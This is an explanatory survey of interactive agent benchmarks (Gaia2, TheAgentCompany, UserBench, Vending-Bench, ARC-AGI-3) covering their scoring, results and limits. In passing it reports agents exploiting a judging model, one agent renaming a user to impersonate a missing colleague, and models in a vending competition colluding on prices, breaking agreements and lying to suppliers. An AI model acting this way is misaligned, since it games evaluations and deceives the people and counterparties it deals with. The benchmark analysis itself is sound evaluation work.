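Gaia2 simulates a phone with twelve apps, including email, a calendar and a taxi service. In one task, the agent has to message the colleagues its user is meeting that day and ask who is ordering the taxi. If nobody replies within three minutes, the agent has to order it. In most benchmarks, a model can think for any length of time between two actions because nothing happens in the meantime, but in Gaia2 time keeps passing while the model writes. A slow agent can therefore miss the deadline.

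*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes 800 scenarios that human annotators wrote for Meta. Each has a schedule of events, some at fixed times and others triggered by the agent's actions. For example, a friend might reply to the agent's message and suggest another time, so the agent has to update the calendar. Another 320 scenarios are altered versions of existing ones. In half of these, tools fail at random and irrelevant messages arrive. In the other half, the agent has to ask other agents to operate the apps.

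The grader compares every action that changes something, such as sending a message, with a list of required actions. The agent has to take the right actions with the right details, in a permitted order and on time, but it can read and search freely. A program checks exact details such as ID numbers, and a language model judges free text. On 450 attempts that people had labelled, this grader agreed with the labels 98% of the time. A language model judging alone agreed 72% of the time, and only 53% of the attempts it passed were real successes. The researchers also found "judge-hacking", in which an agent exploits the judging model's weaknesses, and added checks against it.

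The grader is strict about the number of actions, so an agent that sends a useful extra message can fail. The results below are percentages of scenarios solved, averaged over three runs:

| Model | Carrying out instructions | Time-sensitive tasks | Time-sensitive tasks, with thinking time ignored | All seven categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 69.2 | 0.0 | 34.4 | 42.1 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 31.9 | 5.2 | – | 18.2 |
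| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.9 | 8.1 | 26.7 | 34.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.2 | 7.3 | – | 25.8 |

GPT-5 with high reasoning had the best overall score but failed every time-sensitive task. It could solve about a third of them when its thinking time didn't count, so it failed those because it was too slow. This problem doesn't show up in benchmarks that pause while the agent thinks.

The time-sensitive scores also depend on the scaffold and on how fast a company's servers respond. Froger and colleagues used a scaffold that takes one action at a time, although some tasks call for several actions within a short period. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence of how fast current agents are.

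### Colleagues who have the missing information

TheAgentCompany simulates a software start-up with its own chat, file storage, code repository and project planner. In one of its 175 tasks, the agent fills in a tax form from the company's files. Two questions on the form are ambiguous, so the agent has to ask the finance director about them on the chat. The agent gets five points for a correct form and three for contacting the right director.

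Xu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *TheAgentCompany*, call these scored steps checkpoints and combine them as follows:

score = 0.5 × (points earned / points available) + 0.5 × (1 if the agent passed every checkpoint, otherwise 0)

An agent that earns 4 of 8 points therefore scores 25%, not 50%. The second half of the formula keeps an agent from getting a high score by starting many tasks and finishing none.

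The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 30.3% of the tasks and scored 39.3%. Under the formula, this means it earned an average of about 48% of the available points across all tasks and about 26% on the tasks it failed, so most of its failures were not near misses.

Agents did better on programming than on administration and finance, although many people would find programming harder. They also did badly on tasks that involved the chat. One agent asked a colleague whom to introduce itself to next, received a name, and stopped without contacting that person. Another couldn't find the person it needed, so it renamed another user to that person's name.

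Simulated colleagues appear in only 41 of the tasks, and the rest are ordinary single-instruction tests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet plays the colleagues and helps grade 51 tasks. Xu et al. checked an early version of the 41 tasks and found one conversation that had gone wrong because of a simulated colleague's unclear instructions. They did not measure how well people do on the tasks. Some failures come from the scaffold, which reads web pages as text and often could not close a welcome message on the file storage site.

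*TheMCPCompany* (2025) reuses the simulated company to test agents with a much larger set of tools.

### Preferences that come out gradually

People planning a trip rarely list all their wishes in the first message, so *UserBench* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests agents in 471 scenarios where the user reveals preferences gradually. GPT-4o plays the user, who at first gives only basic facts, such as the dates and the need for a flight and a hotel. The user reveals a preference when the agent asks about the right subject, or after several turns without progress. Even then, the user only hints at it. For example, a user who wants a direct flight might say that their schedule is tight and they like to spend little time in transit.

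The agent searches lists of invented flights, hotels and restaurants, then recommends one option in each category. It gets 1 point for the best-value option that meets all the preferences, 0.8 for any other option that meets them, and 0 for anything else. The score is the average over the categories.

GPT-4o scored highest with 0.329, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro with 0.317 and Claude Sonnet 4 with 0.307. These scores are poor, given that picking at random would score about 0.18 on a typical list, which has one best option, three other correct ones, ten wrong ones and five that don't fit the search. No model drew out more than 27% of the preferences by asking.

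In a second version of the test, agents could recommend several options per category, and only the best one counted. GPT-4o's score rose to 0.710, but the share of preferences it drew out by asking fell from 24% to 13%. An agent can evidently do well in this version by offering many options instead of finding out what the user wants, so the single-choice score better measures whether it understood the user.

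The benchmark covers only travel, with 82 preferences and 902 ways of hinting at them. *UserRL* (2025) adapts it into a training environment called TravelGym. *InfoPO* (2026), which proposes a training method for agents, runs its evaluation on the collection that includes TravelGym. A model trained in TravelGym may learn how its simulated users hint without getting better at understanding real users.

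### One business for a simulated year

An agent can handle each part of a job well and still lose track of the job over several months. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tests this with a simulated vending machine. The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day. It has to find wholesalers, order stock by email, set prices and have the machine refilled. GPT-4o writes the wholesalers' replies, and a formula calculates each day's sales from the price, the weather, the day of the week and the variety of products.

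Each action in Vending-Bench takes between five minutes and five hours of simulated time. But *ARE* (2025), a report on the software behind Gaia2, points out that time advances only when the agent acts, so the agent isn't penalized for thinking slowly. A run lasts up to 2,000 messages, and the score is the agent's final wealth, counting cash, money still in the machine, and unsold stock at wholesale prices.

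Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with an average of $2,218 over five runs. Its worst run ended with $476, less than it started with. In its shortest run, it acted as if a delivery had arrived early, failed to stock the machine, and decided to close the business. When the daily fee continued, it tried to contact the FBI. Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between such breakdowns and the point at which the model's memory filled up.

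The only human participant finished with $844, more than any model had at the end of its worst run. One attempt by one person is too little to show how well people usually do.

The second version runs for a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. Its score is the final bank balance, averaged over five runs.

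In another version, several agents run competing machines and can email one another. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 had the highest average balance, $11,182, in a test with GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and then sold below it. Claude Opus 5 broke 11 agreements and lied to suppliers, according to *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026). The score measures only money, so profits from broken agreements count the same as any others.

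*AutoVend* (2026) describes newer business simulations that also trace gains and losses to particular actions, or score different parts of the job separately.

A real shop can also present problems that the original simulation leaves out. Anthropic had a version of Claude run a small shop in its office, and employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. Customers in the original Vending-Bench can't do this, because a formula determines what they buy.

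### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 consists of simple computer games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The agent can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. In the prompt, the agent is told only that it is playing a game and should win, so it has to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning. Later levels combine the rules of earlier ones.

The nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how the score compares the agent's number of actions with a person's. If a is the number of actions the agent took to complete a level, and h is the median number among people who completed it, then:

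level score = (h / a)², with a cap slightly above 1

If a person needs 10 actions to finish a level and the agent needs 20, the agent scores 25% on that level. If it needs 100, it scores 1%. Later levels have more weight in the total score, and thinking doesn't count as an action.

The foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games. It had ten people try each game and kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level. But a typical person wouldn't solve them all. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

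Only 25 games are public, and 110 are private. Half of the private games are for testing commercial models. These games pass through the AI companies' servers, so ARC Prize requires the companies not to keep the data. The other half are for a competition, and very few people have access to them. This benchmark is much better protected against contamination than the other four.

Scores on the private games used for commercial models rose quickly during 2026:

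| Month | Model | Standard set-up | Set-up with the provider's memory features |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The September figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the higher November figures come from ARC Prize's *Results*. The *Results* page doesn't label the set-up, but Claude's 97.7% presumably comes from the one with memory features. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz gives the standard scores for November in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (both 2026).

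### Why one model scored both 70.3% and 100%

The two set-ups differ in what the model keeps from earlier moves. In the standard one, it keeps only any notes it writes in its visible replies. In the other, called the Provider Adapter, it also keeps its private reasoning, and it summarises long conversations instead of losing the oldest part.

OpenAI drew attention to this difference in July. It found that the standard set-up discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Turning on both memory features raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model produced about a sixth as much output. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that a standard set-up without provider-specific settings keeps comparisons fair. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score.

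The memory features helped GPT-6 Astra more than extra reasoning did. It scored 96.7% with the memory features and reasoning set to "none", compared with 62.7% on the standard set-up with maximum reasoning. On the standard set-up, it also scored higher with no reasoning (35.2%) than with low reasoning (17.5%). This may be because a model without private reasoning does more of its thinking in its visible replies, which the standard set-up keeps.

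GPT-6.2 Astra's 100% score shows that it can work out all the games when it remembers what it has learned, which is closer to how people use it in OpenAI's own products. Its 70.3% score measures how well it does when it has to decide what to write down. The set-up also affects which model ranks first, since Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the standard one.

The rise from under 1% to 100% came from both better models and a better set-up. On the standard set-up alone, the best score rose from 0.5% to 79% in eight months.

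The memory features are general tools, unlike a scaffold designed for particular games. One such scaffold, from researchers at Duke University, raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but left it at 0% on another. ARC Prize's standard set-up was meant to exclude this kind of help, but it also excluded memory that agents normally have.

The benchmark has little room left to separate the best models. ARC Prize also points out that its games have fixed rules and goals, so a perfect score doesn't show that an agent can handle open-ended real-world problems.

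### What a changing test costs

Randomness matters more in a long test because its effects can build up. A shopkeeper who orders stock a week late sells less, and then has less money for the next order. Without its worst run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average on Vending-Bench would have been about $2,650 instead of $2,218. More runs would give a steadier average, but each one takes 5–10 hours and about 25 million tokens.

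High costs can also discourage repeated runs. GPT-6 Astra's runs on the private ARC-AGI-3 games cost between $17,000 and $50,000 each, depending on the settings, although ARC Prize's testing policy sets a limit of $10,000. The policy also calls for a single run rather than an average of several, so readers can't tell how much of a small lead is luck. Human testers cost about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 per game completed.

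Grading is also harder, because a grader has to allow for more reasonable responses when the situation changes. Building TheAgentCompany's environment, tasks and graders took 20 people about 3,000 hours.

Simulated people and markets need checking too. Vending-Bench uses GPT-4o's estimates of how strongly prices affect sales, so an agent's profits there are a poor forecast of what it would earn with a real vending machine. ARC-AGI-3 avoids this problem because its games are ordinary programs with exact rules, but of these benchmarks, it resembles everyday work the least.

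The table shows which gaps in older benchmarks each of these tests addresses, with tau-bench for comparison:

| Benchmark | Conversation | Changing environment | Process measures | Repeated runs | Protection from contamination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaia2 | In some tasks, with the user or other agents | Yes, even while the agent thinks | Checks every action that changes something | Three | Weak: also released for training |
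| TheAgentCompany | With colleagues, in 41 of 175 tasks | Only through colleagues' replies | Checkpoints with partial credit | None reported | Weak: tasks are public |
| UserBench | Yes | No, but preferences emerge gradually | Share of preferences drawn out, reported separately | Not in the main results | Weak: also used for training |
| Vending-Bench | Emails with suppliers | Yes, but only when the agent acts | None in the score | Five | Partial: no fixed answers to memorise |
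| ARC-AGI-3 | No | Only in response to moves | Number of actions compared with people's | One | Strong: 110 private games |
| Tau-bench | Yes | Mainly through the customer | Few | Yes, with pass^k | Weak: tasks and answers are public |
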